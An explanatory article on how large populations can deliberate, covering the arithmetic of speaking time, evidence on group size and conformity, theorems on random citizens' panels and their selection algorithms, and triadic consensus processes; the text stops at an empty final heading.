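# Deliberation at scale: how large populations can decide together without everyone speaking to everyone

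## Why one conversation cannot include everyone

In deliberation, people exchange reasons before making a decision together. Juries, committees, parliaments and town meetings all sometimes deliberate, and deliberative democracy, a school of political theory, holds that public decisions owe much of their legitimacy to such discussion among equals. But a conversation has room for only a handful of people, perhaps a few dozen under a good chair, while a city or country has thousands or millions of members who will have to live with the result. Deliberation at scale refers to methods that let a large population decide by discussion even though most of its members never speak to one another. Political scientists and psychologists have worked on the problem for decades, and computer scientists have more recently contributed theorems about small groups and software that runs or summarises discussions.

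McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, define deliberation as weighing evidence together with the goal of a shared decision. They require people to give reasons for what they want the group to do and to listen attentively and respectfully to others. Voting requires neither, since a voter can mark a ballot alone and never explain it. People who answer an opinion poll are not even deciding anything. McKinney and Chwalisz consider online platforms such as Polis, whose users write short statements and vote on other people's, closer to "opinion-mapping" than to deliberation, though they acknowledge that others use "deliberation" more broadly.

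Negotiation is harder to separate from deliberation, because negotiators also talk and reach joint decisions. But negotiators give way because of what the other side could do if the talks broke down, whereas people who deliberate give way because an argument convinced them. An employer and a union, for example, can meet halfway on a wage while each still thinks its own figure is the fair one. Goel and Lee (2016), in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, built a mathematical model of small groups that treats opinions as fixed, and they concede that political theorists would ask for more, namely a reasoned exchange of information. Real meetings usually combine some argument, some bargaining and a vote at the end.

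### The arithmetic of speaking and listening

Suppose everyone at a meeting speaks for one minute while everyone else listens. Ten people need ten minutes. A thousand people need almost 17 hours, and a million need about 694 days without a break. If the million split into 100,000 groups of ten that talk at the same time, they all finish in ten minutes.

The total time people spend listening grows faster than the length of the meeting. If *n* people speak for one minute each, the meeting lasts *n* minutes and all *n* people sit through it, which takes *n*² minutes of their combined time. For a thousand people that is a million minutes, or roughly 16,700 hours. For a million people it is about 1.9 million years. If the population is divided into groups of ten, each person spends ten minutes however large the population is, and the total for a million people falls to about 19 years. However,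 each person then hears only nine others and misses the remaining 999,990.

Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political philosopher, considered the same difficulty from the chair's position in *The Chairman's Problem* (1961). A chair who wants to treat everybody equally divides the length of the meeting, *m*, by the number of participants, *n*. In a three-hour meeting, 12 people would get 15 minutes each, but 5,400 people, about the turnout at the largest assemblies of ancient Athens, would get two seconds each. The chair therefore has to start from *k*, the shortest time in which anyone can make a worthwhile point. The number of speakers is then *m*/*k*, which does not depend on *n*. If *k* is 15 minutes, 12 people can speak in a three-hour meeting whether 48 or 5,400 attend, and in the larger meeting 449 out of every 450 people stay silent. Hearing all 5,400 would take 150 days of nine hours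 each.

De Jouvenel also saw that a chance to speak does not guarantee an audience. He imagined a radio producer who gives ten minutes to every applicant, in random order, until the list runs out. Listeners stop tuning in as the days pass, and the applicants with late slots speak to almost nobody. A chair therefore has to ration the audience's attention as well as speaking time.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl (2015) calculated in *On Democracy* that giving 10,000 citizens ten minutes each to speak would take more than 200 eight-hour days. He acknowledged that most people at a town meeting keep quiet because someone has already made their point, because they have made up their minds, or because they have stage fright. Dahl thought that this reduced the time needed but did not solve the problem. The few who speak become, in effect, representatives of the rest, and nothing ensures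 that they resemble them. Elected representatives cannot talk with everyone either. A member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 adult constituents would need more than twenty years, working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

### Limits that bite earlier

A discussion among thirty people can go wrong long before it runs out of time. Goel and Lee give three reasons: people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, groups have a natural size limit, and members of large groups disengage. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, add the pressure to conform. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

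Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*. They randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten, and asked each group to discuss a case of student plagiarism for about 20 minutes. Before the discussion, every student ranked 13 issues by their importance to the case. Afterwards, they ranked the issues again by their importance in what the group had said and agreed. In the groups of five, people's later rankings were closest to those of the members with whom they had traded remarks. In the groups of ten, that link disappeared and the rankings moved towards those of whoever had talked most. Discussion in the larger groups was also more like a series of speeches, with longer turns (22 words on average against 17) and fewer interruptions.

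Random assignment makes this good evidence that size changes how people influence one another. But 20 groups of students is a small sample, and the rankings measured what people took away from the meeting, not whether they decided well. A facilitator, a person or program that runs a discussion and shares out the speaking time, might also hold a group of ten together.

The argument from working memory, the store that holds the items a person is currently thinking about, is looser. Psychologists agree that the store is small but disagree about the nature of its limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes an early estimate of about seven items, a later one of about four, and a rival theory that sets no fixed number and holds that each added item blurs the others. The step from items to people is also only an analogy, since twelve people may have only three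 different arguments between them.

Krems, Dunbar and Neuberg, in *Something to talk about*, tested another explanation for why casual conversations rarely exceed four people, which is that people struggle to keep track of what each of the others thinks. If so, a conversation about an absent person's thoughts should have room for one fewer participant. They recorded 175 conversations on a university campus and found an average of 2.3 people when the talk concerned an absent person's thoughts, 3.1 when it mentioned an absent person in some other way, and 3.4 when it concerned nobody absent. This pattern fits their explanation better than it fits a limit on hearing or on memory for facts, but it would also appear if people saved gossip for small groups. They restrict their claim to everyday talk and exclude juries and business meetings, which are much closer to deliberation.

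Goel and Lee cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's 1992 work, the origin of the popular figure of 150 stable relationships per person, as evidence of a natural limit on group size. Later work has largely undermined that evidence. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation from primate brains to human groups with other data and methods, and obtained 95 per cent confidence intervals of 4 to 520 people and of 2 to 336. These intervals are too wide to help anyone choose the size of a discussion group, and Dunbar's figure concerned how many people someone can know rather than how many can hold a discussion.

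Conformity has much stronger support in laboratory experiments. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to judge the length of a line after they had heard several people, all working for him, give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found that participants gave the wrong answer too 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. On questions of political opinion, the conformity rate was 38 per cent. *Manufacturing Pessimism* notes that about 68 per cent of the answers given under pressure in Asch's own experiments were independent, a fact that textbooks tend to neglect.

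The effect is real, but it is less clear how it applies to deliberation. Asch's confederates were unanimous and gave no reasons, whereas people who deliberate usually disagree and have to explain themselves. The review *Majority rules* reports that people are more likely to adopt an answer when more others hold it. That can be a mistake or good sense, depending on whether the others reached it independently.

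Disengagement is the most familiar of these worries. People pull a rope less hard in a team than alone, and *Making better decisions in groups* lists conditions that encourage such loafing, including the beliefs that nobody can identify one's contribution and that the group can do without it, both of which come easily in a crowd. Yet loafing does not always make large groups perform worse. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016), 47 teams of between 1 and 32 people mapped typhoon damage from a stream of Twitter messages. Team members put in less effort than people who worked alone, but the largest teams still outperformed an equal number of solitary workers because they collaborated more. Only four teams had 32 members, though, and mapping, unlike discussion, divides into separate jobs.

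Practitioners have reached a similar view from experience. Friedman (2006), an organiser of public discussions in the United States, wrote in *Deliberative Democracy and the Problem of Scope* that adding people and territory tends to make a deliberation less intense and coherent. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Together with the experiment by Fay and colleagues, it makes a fair case for groups of fewer than ten, but not for any exact number.

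### Time as a political choice

Nick Vlahos (2026), in *Why Millions Can Deliberate*, thinks this way of posing the problem mistakes the cause. When people say a million people cannot deliberate, he argues, they usually mean that a million people cannot all stop work, travel, prepare, talk and go home without disrupting the economy. In his view, modern societies treat democracy as something to do outside working hours. Small citizens' panels look feasible because they fit around the working week, and Vlahos, who organises such panels himself, calls them a workaround. He wants the state to treat participation as civic labour, with protected time and public pay, as it already does to a limited extent for jury duty. It could, for example, hold regular paid days of national discussion. His precedent is Athens, which paid citizens to take part and where a council chosen by lot prepared business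 for a mass assembly that could reject its proposals.

Vlahos is right that the hours a citizen can give to public business depend on wages, care work and the law, and that most discussions of scale take those hours as given. Friedman, too, starts his list of obstacles with the many other demands on citizens' time. But giving citizens more time would not make room for everyone in a single conversation. A paid eight-hour day has 480 minutes, enough for 480 one-minute speeches in one hall, whether a thousand people attend or a million. The same day spent in groups of ten gives every participant 48 minutes. In Athens, pay helped to fill the assembly, but de Jouvenel estimated from the length of surviving speeches that a session from sunrise to sunset had room for a dozen speakers at most. Vlahos's argument is best read as a case for many publicly funded conversations at once, though he does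 not estimate the cost.

### Ways round the limit

The methods that exist all give up the single conversation, and they fall into five families.

- Organisers can use sortition, the drawing of lots, to pick a mini-public, a small body of ordinary citizens that deliberates on behalf of the rest; the citizens' assembly, its best-known form, typically has 50 to 200 members according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).
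- A chain of small groups can pass a decision along, so that each group starts from what earlier groups concluded, which is the design that Goel and Lee analyse.
- Many small groups can discuss a question in parallel, a practical arrangement at large scale as *Deliberation via Matching* (2025) notes, after which an aggregation rule (a procedure that turns many answers into one, such as a majority vote) combines their results.
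- Representatives can deliberate for the people who chose them.
- Software can condense what thousands of people have written into something short enough to read, a job that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers impossible for a human mediator faced with a hundred or a thousand opinions.

Many real processes combine them. Deliberative polls, for instance, draw a random sample and then divide it into small groups.

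McKinney and Chwalisz distinguish five senses of "scale" in deliberation. Scaling out means including more people in a single process. Scaling up moves deliberation to a higher level of government, such as the transnational level, and scaling across increases the number of processes. Scaling deep gives processes more influence over what governments do, and scaling in improves the quality of the discussion. From here on, "scale" means scaling out, since that is where the arithmetic above poses a problem. McKinney and Chwalisz are wary of prioritizing it. They argue that trust between strangers grows slowly, often over coffee between sessions, and that a drive for numbers could weaken it. They do not oppose scaling out, however, because a process that reaches only a tiny share of the population can't easily claim to speak for it.

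### What would count as a better decision

When a town has to choose a flood barrier, whether a given design will hold back a given tide is a question of fact, so the group's answer can be judged by how close it is to the truth. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) applies this standard when it defines a group's accuracy as the probability that the group ends up with the better of two options, in a model whose members may withhold information for strategic reasons. The same standard applies to the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average or median of many independent estimates often beats most of the individual ones.

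How much of the riverside view to give up for safety depends on what the townspeople want, so a good decision on that question is one that comes close to what the population prefers. A separate standard is whether residents who took no part in the meetings accept the result, since they may fight it whatever its other merits. A decision can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a panel of engineers could get the facts right but propose a plan that residents reject, or a popular plan could rest on a false belief about the tide.

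Theorists have given the preference standard an exact form. They picture the options as positions in a space and give each person an ideal point, the option that person likes best; the nearer an option lies to it, the better the person likes that option. The social cost of an option *x* is the sum of its distances from everyone's ideal point:

D(x) = d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, xₙ)

The generalised median is the option with the lowest social cost. For example, five people might want to spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 million on the barrier.

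| Option | Distances from the five people | Social cost | Cost relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 | 15 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 8 | 12 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 7 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 6 | 12 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 0 | 30 | 2.73 |

Option 3 is the generalised median. It is also the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. It beats option 4 by three votes to two and option 10 by four to one. On a line, the generalised median and the Condorcet winner are always the same when the number of people is odd, but in more complex spaces a Condorcet winner may not exist. The average of the five ideal points is 4, because the one big spender pulls it up. If that person wanted to spend 100 million instead of 10, the average would rise to 22 and the median would stay at 3.

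The last column of the table relates to distortion, which is the social cost of the option a mechanism picks divided by the social cost of the best option. A perfect mechanism has a distortion of 1. Theorists' bounds on distortion cover the worst case over every arrangement of people and options that fits the information the mechanism has. Ballots carry rather little information, because a ranking shows which option a person prefers but not by how much.

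In a small example, ten people choose between an option at 0 and an option at 2. Five of them are at 0, and the other five are just to the right of 1, so they barely prefer the option at 2. The vote splits five to five. If the tie-break picks the option at 2, the social cost is about 15, against about 5 for the option at 0, a distortion of almost 3. Breaking ties the other way doesn't help, because in the mirror image of this arrangement the ballots are the same but the option at 0 is the bad one. Goel and colleagues report that no voting rule based only on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3 without using chance, and that rules that do use chance cannot guarantee less than 2.11. Discussion might do better, since people who talk can find out how much each of them cares.

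The distance model does not measure whether a decision is correct. If the five numbers in the table were guesses at the depth of a river that is really 9 metres deep, the outlier at 10 would be the best answer and the median would be badly wrong. The model also assumes that a unit of distance matters equally for everyone, and its basic form keeps the ideal points fixed, although much of the purpose of deliberation is to change minds. Suppose a discussion moves the people at 2 and 3 to 4. Option 4 is now the generalised median, with a distortion of 1, but its distortion is 1.09 when measured against people's earlier opinions. Goel and Lee would use the later opinions, provided people have exchanged enough information. When only a few members of a population have taken part, most of its opinions have not changed, and whether the discussion brought the outcome closer to what the population wants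 can depend on which set of opinions is used.

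## Theorems on letting a random sample decide

The simplest way to decide for a large population is to draw a panel by lot, let it deliberate, and adopt its choice. Every member costs money, so organisers want a small panel, but a small panel may by chance differ greatly from the population. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, worked out how large the panel has to be. In their model, *n* people face *m* options, and a panel of *k* people picks the option with the lowest social cost among its own members. If the panel is drawn at random, the expected distortion for the whole population is the average over all possible panels.

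### Why draw lots at all

Organisers could instead pick the panel by a fixed rule, such as choosing the *k* most typical people. With any such rule, though, the options may happen to suit exactly those people. In the worst case that Caragiannis and colleagues construct, option A lies just under 3 units from each panellist and just under 5 from everyone else, while option B lies 3 units from each panellist and only 1 from everyone else. The panel slightly prefers A, but if the panel is a tiny share of the population, the total distance from the population to A is nearly five times the total distance to B. The exact bound is 5 − 12*k*/(*n* + 2*k*), so a small panel picked by a fixed rule cannot guarantee a distortion much below 5.

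Any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of serving, *k*/*n*, guarantees an expected distortion of at most 3 − 2*k*/*n*. The proof mainly uses the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The panellists are on average at least as close to their own choice as to the option that is best for the population, so the distance between the two options is at most twice the panellists' average distance from the best one. Each person outside the panel is therefore at most that much further from the panel's choice than from the best option. Because everyone is equally likely to serve, the panellists' average distance from the best option is, in expectation, the same as the population's. The population's expected average distance from the panel's choice is therefore at most three times its average distance from the best option. The bound is lower than 3 by 2*k*/*n* because the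 panellists as a group lose nothing.

With unlimited options, no lottery can guarantee anything better, because there could be a tailor-made option for every possible panel. Even with only two options, giving everyone an equal chance of serving is not enough, because it also matters who serves together. Suppose half the population sits at one point and half at another, and a coin toss puts one entire half on the panel. Everyone has an equal chance and the panel contains half the population, yet the expected distortion can come close to 2.

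### How many people are enough

The natural remedy is a uniform draw, in which every possible group of *k* people is equally likely. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which a lottery draws a panel of two from ten people to choose among three options. There are 45 possible pairs, and ties go to option 1.

| Option | Social cost | Pairs that choose it | Distortion if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
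| 1 | 101 | 17 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 39 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 49 | 10 | 1.26 |

The expected cost is (17 × 101 + 18 × 39 + 10 × 49)/45, or about 64.6. Dividing by 39 gives an expected distortion of about 1.66. Two people are too few, since they find the best option in only 18 of the 45 draws.

The main theorem, for larger panels, is that a uniform draw of the order of (1/ε²) ln(*m*/ε) people has an expected distortion of at most 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the expected cost is within 10 per cent of the lowest possible. The number of people needed does not depend on the size of the population.

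To see why, take the best option and one rival, and call the distance between them *D*. For each person, subtract the distance to the rival from the distance to the best option. The difference lies between −*D* and *D*, and its average over the population is negative because the best option has the lower total distance. The panel can choose the rival only if the average over its members is zero or more. By an inequality that Serfling proved in 1974 for draws without replacement, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as *k* grows, however large the population is. Each additional rival adds another chance of error, but because of this exponential decline, the panel has to grow only with the logarithm of *m*. Very bad rivals need a separate argument, since choosing one even rarely could do serious harm. For such a rival to win, at least a third of the panel must come from the small minority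 who are far from the best option.

A panel is also most likely to err when the error does little harm. Suppose 55 per cent of people sit exactly at one option and 45 per cent at the other. A random panel of 100 picks the wrong option in about 16 per cent of draws, if a coin toss settles ties. But people's average distance from the wrong option is only 22 per cent greater than from the right one, so the expected distortion is about 1.035. With a split of 70 to 30, the average distance is more than twice as great for the wrong option, but the panel picks it less than once in 10,000 draws.

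The theorem is much less encouraging once its constants are considered. The published proof uses panels of (12.5/ε²) ln(144*m*/ε) people, but it mistakenly treats numbers between −*D* and *D* as if they spanned a range of *D*. Using the true range of 2*D* raises 12.5 to 50. For ten options and ε = 0.1, the corrected formula requires about 48,000 people. A thousand options would require about 71,000, only half as many again. Real citizens' assemblies are so much smaller that the only guarantee that applies to them is the one just below 3.

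These sizes are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary. Caragiannis and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of ln(*m* − 1)/(288ε²) for cases with more than ten million options, which is a tiny fraction of the upper bound. They also ran simulations on survey data from 2,498 Austrians and 32,561 Americans, treating personal characteristics such as sex and education as positions in space and each respondent's position as a possible option. Average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew to 40 members. This is reassuring about the constants, but the simulations based distances on personal characteristics with random weights and used a computer to find each panel's best option.

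### Unlucky panels

A panel can have low average distortion and still, on rare occasions, choose very badly. Suppose that, of a million people, 100 sit at option A and all the others at option B. If a uniform draw of 100 picks exactly those at A, the panel chooses A, with a distortion of 9,999. The chance of this is negligible, and *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) shows that such bad choices are rare in general. For any number *T* greater than 2, a panel's choice may lie more than *T* times as far from the best option as the average person does, but the probability of this falls exponentially with the size of the panel. When the choice lies within that distance, distortion is at most 1 + *T*, so large panels rarely have a distortion much above 3.

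Fair Greedy Capture, a method that Ebadian and Micha (2024) introduced in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, rules out the worst panels altogether. It needs to know where everyone sits in the space, and works as follows:

1. Grow a ball around every person at the same speed until one ball contains *n*/*k* people (rounded up).
2. Draw one of those people by lot for the panel, and set the rest of that ball aside.
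3. Keep growing the balls around the people who remain, and repeat.
4. When too few people remain to fill a ball, draw at most one of them, and fill any empty seats by lot from everyone not yet on the panel.

Everyone still has a *k*/*n* chance of being selected. In the example of a million people, each ball has to contain 10,000. The people at B fill 99 balls, and the remaining 9,900 share the last ball with the 100 people at A. At most one panellist can come from A, so the panel always chooses B.

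Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with three or more panellists, no panel the method can produce has a distortion above 127. With one or two, the distortion can grow with the population. The bound of 127 is weak, but it holds for every draw and every population size. No fixed rule can guarantee a distortion much below 5, so the true ceiling lies between about 5 and 127. The method also keeps an expected distortion of 1 + ε, with panels of order (1/ε³) ln(*m*/ε). In the simulations, it beat the uniform draw on average and produced fewer extreme panels. In the American data, about 8.3 per cent of people shared exactly the same characteristics, and uniform draws sometimes gave them too few seats.

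Fair Greedy Capture needs more information than a uniform draw, which requires only a list of names. It needs a distance between every two people that reflects how well one could stand in for the other. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether such a distance exists. In two surveys, they asked 1,727 people in Britain which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. A single distance formula, with weights learned from some respondents, predicted between 69 and 76 per cent of other respondents' choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some choices also followed a pattern that no symmetrical distance can reproduce. People who were very concerned about climate change strongly preferred members who shared that concern, while fairly concerned people had no comparable objection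 to members more concerned than themselves.

### Does the panel find its own best option?

The theorems assume that the panel identifies the option with the lowest social cost for its members. Brustle and colleagues doubt this, since a panel may run out of time and its members may bargain strategically. They therefore studied panels that only come close to the best option when dividing a budget among *m* projects. If the social cost of the panel's division for its own members is at most, say, 1.2 times the lowest possible, then the expected social cost for the population is also at most 1.2 times its lowest, plus a sampling error ε. The required panel size is of order (*m*/ε²) ln(1/ε), which grows in proportion to the number of projects because a budget can be split in infinitely many ways.

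If the panel only votes on rankings, the limits of voting apply again. Caragiannis and colleagues calculate that their panel size then gives a distortion of 3 + ε under the best deterministic voting rule. Distortions near 1 therefore depend on discussion revealing how much each member cares, which the theorems assume but do not explain.

The theorems also hold everyone's ideal point fixed, but they can still apply when deliberation changes people's minds. If each person would change their mind in the same way whichever panel they sat on, the panel's opinions after deliberating are a random sample of those the whole population would hold after deliberating, and the theorems apply to those opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin, whom Brustle and colleagues follow here, holds that a panel should approximate what the whole population would think after deliberating. But a persuasive member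 or a slanted briefing could move the whole room at once. In that case the errors no longer cancel out, and adding members does not help. Finding out how far real panels move, and why, takes experiments with control groups.

### Who agrees to serve

These theorems assume that those drawn will serve, and this is the assumption that fails most plainly. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, put typical response rates at 2 to 5 per cent. For Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 people in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible members, and 1,715 people volunteered. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, estimated that education had the strongest effect on who volunteered, and that older, urban and male invitees also volunteered more often.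 In an Austrian field experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, found that volunteers also differed from the population in locus of control, the degree to which people believe they control what happens to them.

Larger panels do not remove this bias. Suppose 55 per cent of a population favours a plan, but only 2 per cent of its supporters volunteer, compared with 4 per cent of its opponents. Supporters then make up only 38 per cent of the volunteers, and drawing a larger panel from that pool makes the wrong answer more certain. Small panels add sampling error to the bias, and *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (DemocracySpot, 2023) criticises this combination. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 people will, 37 per cent of the time, include no one from a minority that makes up 1 per cent of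 the population.

Organisers respond with quotas. They invite thousands of people at random, collect the volunteers in a pool, and draw a panel that must contain, for example, between 19 and 21 women among 40 members, with similar limits for age, education and region. Finding even one panel that meets every quota is computationally hard. Older programs added people one at a time and did not account for each person's overall chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues examined one of them, LEGACY, on ten real pools. In the largest, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4 per cent, but LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less.

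Their replacement, LEXIMIN, first makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It raised the minimum in that pool to 2.6 per cent. It builds a short list of valid panels and calculates the probability of drawing each one, so organisers can hold the final draw in public with lottery machines. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used it for more than 40 panels.

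Giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection still does not give everyone in the population an equal chance, because some groups volunteer more readily than others. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues propose making each volunteer's chance of selection inversely proportional to the estimated probability that such a person volunteers. A volunteer from a group in which 1 per cent volunteer would have five times the chance of one from a group in which 5 per cent do. This comes closer to the uniform draw that the theorems assume, but the estimates depend on recorded characteristics, and no weighting can bring in people who would never volunteer.

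Later algorithms address other weaknesses. LEXIMIN can give some volunteers very high chances, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) seeks a better balance between very high and very low chances. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) object that LEXIMIN chooses among only a few panels, so some volunteers almost always or almost never serve together. The coin-toss panels described earlier show why that could matter. Their algorithm gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, as if organisers drew names at random and started again until a draw fit. It succeeded on 78 of 86 real pools. People who lie about their characteristics gain less from it than from LEXIMIN, but individual chances are somewhat less equal. The first stage can also be difficult in Germany, where municipalities keep the population registers and organisers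 must first choose which towns to invite from. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for this choice.

Some members then fail to turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) found higher dropout among young people, racial minorities and those with the least education across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Its method uses past dropout rates to choose the alternates most likely to restore the quotas. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) instead gives a method for choosing a panel that should stay balanced even if those rates are wrong, and finds that requiring more equal chances of selection makes the panel less balanced.

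The theorems need a panel that resembles the population in its opinions, but quotas correct only the characteristics they cover. Kalayci and colleagues drew panels of 40 from 1,151 survey respondents and compared each panel's levels of concern about climate change with those of all the respondents. After a uniform draw, an average of 3.8 seats would have had to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the respondents. Quotas on seven demographic characteristics left the figure at 3.8, and adding party reduced it only to 3.6, although party and concern were correlated. A quota on concern itself reduced it to 1.4. Organisers can ask volunteers about their opinions, but they cannot fill a quota if too few people with a given opinion volunteer. At Climate Assembly UK, people who were not at all concerned about climate change were due 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only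 four of them had volunteered.

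## Theorems on passing a decision through many small groups

A random panel has to reach its decision in one meeting, but the panels that the theorems require are far too large for that. Another line of work uses groups of two or three people, each of which settles on a result and passes it to the next group as a starting point. Theorems about this process concern how close the last result comes to the generalised median of the whole population.

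### How groups of three pass tokens

Goel and Lee give each of the *n* participants a token, which works as a transferable vote. The process then repeats these steps:

1. A program draws three tokens at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. The people who hold those tokens meet and agree on one participant whose opinion they will all support. It can be someone outside the group.
3. That participant receives the three tokens.
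4. The program draws again, and continues until one participant holds every token. That person's opinion is the decision.

Suppose the five residents want to spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 million on a flood barrier, and the first draw brings together those at 1, 4 and 10. Option 4 wins a majority vote against anything lower, because the residents at 4 and 10 prefer it, and against anything higher, because those at 1 and 4 prefer it. The triad therefore supports 4, and the tokens are now at 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The option at 10 is eliminated, and would have been even if that resident had wanted 100 million. The residents at 1 and 10 have no tokens left, so they attend no more meetings.

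One triad can miss option 3, the best one. *Triadic Consensus* (Goel and Lee, 2012), an early version of the idea for opinions on a line, works out the odds for the whole process. Among *n* people, the winner's place in line follows the same pattern as the number of heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the five residents, option 3 wins with a probability of 6/16, options 2 and 4 with 4/16 each, and options 1 and 10 with 1/16 each, so the expected distortion is about 1.18. With 1,000 people, the winner is between 468th and 532nd in line in 95 per cent of runs. If their opinions are evenly spaced, the expected distortion is about 1.001.

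### Why pairs cannot discount an extreme member

A group of two cannot settle a disagreement by majority. Goel and Lee assume that a pair's result lies somewhere between its members' opinions and depends only on how those opinions relate to each other, a condition they call local consistency. If one person is at 0 and the other at 50, swapping them changes nothing, so the result must on average be 25. Whether the two split the difference or toss a coin, their meeting does not change the expected mean position of the tokens. The expected final decision is therefore the mean of the original opinions, no matter how many pairs meet or how an organiser chooses them. Extreme opinions can pull that mean a long way from the median.

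In the proof's example with 101 people, 51 want to spend nothing, and the other 50 want to spend 1 million, 2 million and so on up to 50 million. Spending nothing is the generalised median, and a majority wants it, but the average is 12.6 million. The social cost is 1,275 at zero and about 1,435 at the average, a ratio of 9/8. Random variation around the average cannot lower the expected cost, because the social cost curves upwards on both sides of its minimum. Goel and Lee conclude that no sequence of pairs can guarantee a large population a ratio below 9/8.

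A simpler example shows that the limit is harsher. Suppose 100 people are at option 0 and one dissenter is at option 1. The average opinion is 1/101, so with pairs the dissenter's option must win an average of once in every 101 runs. When it wins, the social cost is 100 instead of 1, so the expected distortion is 1.98. This approaches 2 as the majority grows, so pairs do no better here than adopting one random person's opinion. With groups of three, the dissenter's chance of winning is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, because the dissenter's tokens can increase only when a draw picks them at least twice.

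### Median graphs

The argument for triads requires any three people to have a natural middle. The options can be represented as junctions in a road network, where the distance between two options is the number of road sections on the shortest route between them. The network is a median graph if, for any three junctions, there is exactly one junction that lies on a shortest route between every pair of the three.

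Lines, trees and street grids are all median graphs. A grid could represent a barrier's height in one direction and its length in the other, if people judge the two independently. If three residents want heights of 1, 3 and 6 and lengths of 5, 2 and 4 respectively, their middle is the median height, 3, and the median length, 4. A triangle, in which each of three options is one step from the other two, is not a median graph because no option lies between the others. Goel and Lee prove that median graphs are exactly the networks in which every three people have a Condorcet winner, and that this winner is also the generalised median of the three.

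We can also describe the options in a median graph by a list of yes-or-no questions, so that the distance between two options is the number of questions on which they differ. For the flood barrier, the questions are whether to spend more than 1 million, more than 2 million, and so on. The middle of three options then follows the majority on every question. Of the residents at 1, 4 and 10 million, two would spend more than 3 million but only one would spend more than 4 million, so the middle option is 4 million.

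### How close triads come

Each question divides the tokens into two camps, and a triad always gives all three of its tokens to the camp that held at least two. A camp with *X* of the *n* tokens is therefore *X*/(*n* − *X*) times as likely to gain a token as to lose one. A camp of 550 out of 1,000 starts with odds of only 1.22 to 1 in each exchange, but the odds improve as it grows, and the camp of 450 ends up with all the tokens in fewer than one run in 1,000. A minority has a real chance of winning only if the camps are almost equal, and then its victory adds little to the social cost. Adding up the questions gives the main theorem, which is that with probability close to 1, the distortion is at most 1 plus an error of order √(log *n*/*n*). This error shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

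The constants matter for small populations. Goel and Lee's *Large-Scale Decision-Making via Small Group Interactions*, an earlier version of the 2016 paper, gives an explicit error term, 6√(*c* ln *n*/*n*), where *c* sets the allowed risk of failure. With *c* = 2, distortion is guaranteed to be at most about 1.03 for a million people and 1.71 for a thousand. Typical performance is much better. On a square grid of any odd width with nine people at every point, the process finds the exact centre with a probability above 99.4 per cent.

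The process needs about log² *n* meetings per person on average, up to a constant, which is only four times as many for a million people as for a thousand. Settling a single yes-or-no question among 1,000 people takes roughly 7,000 draws, or about 21 places in a triad per person. This average is misleading because people who lose their tokens early drop out, while those who collect tokens are invited repeatedly. Also, towards the end, most draws turn up two or three tokens belonging to the same person, who then wins without any discussion.

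The theorem also requires the participants' own opinions to form a median graph. Each triad gives its tokens to a person, so somebody has to hold the middle opinion. The three residents who want different heights and lengths need a fourth who wants a height of 3 and a length of 4, and they need to know that this person exists. Goel and Lee acknowledge that discovering other people's opinions would take time and tools that their model leaves out. They also study a simpler rule that avoids this problem. Each member votes for one of the other two, and a member who gets two votes takes the tokens. On a 21-by-21 grid with five tokens per person, the centre won 44.7 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs, and one of the middle nine points won 99.6 per cent.

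### Why honest bargaining is an equilibrium

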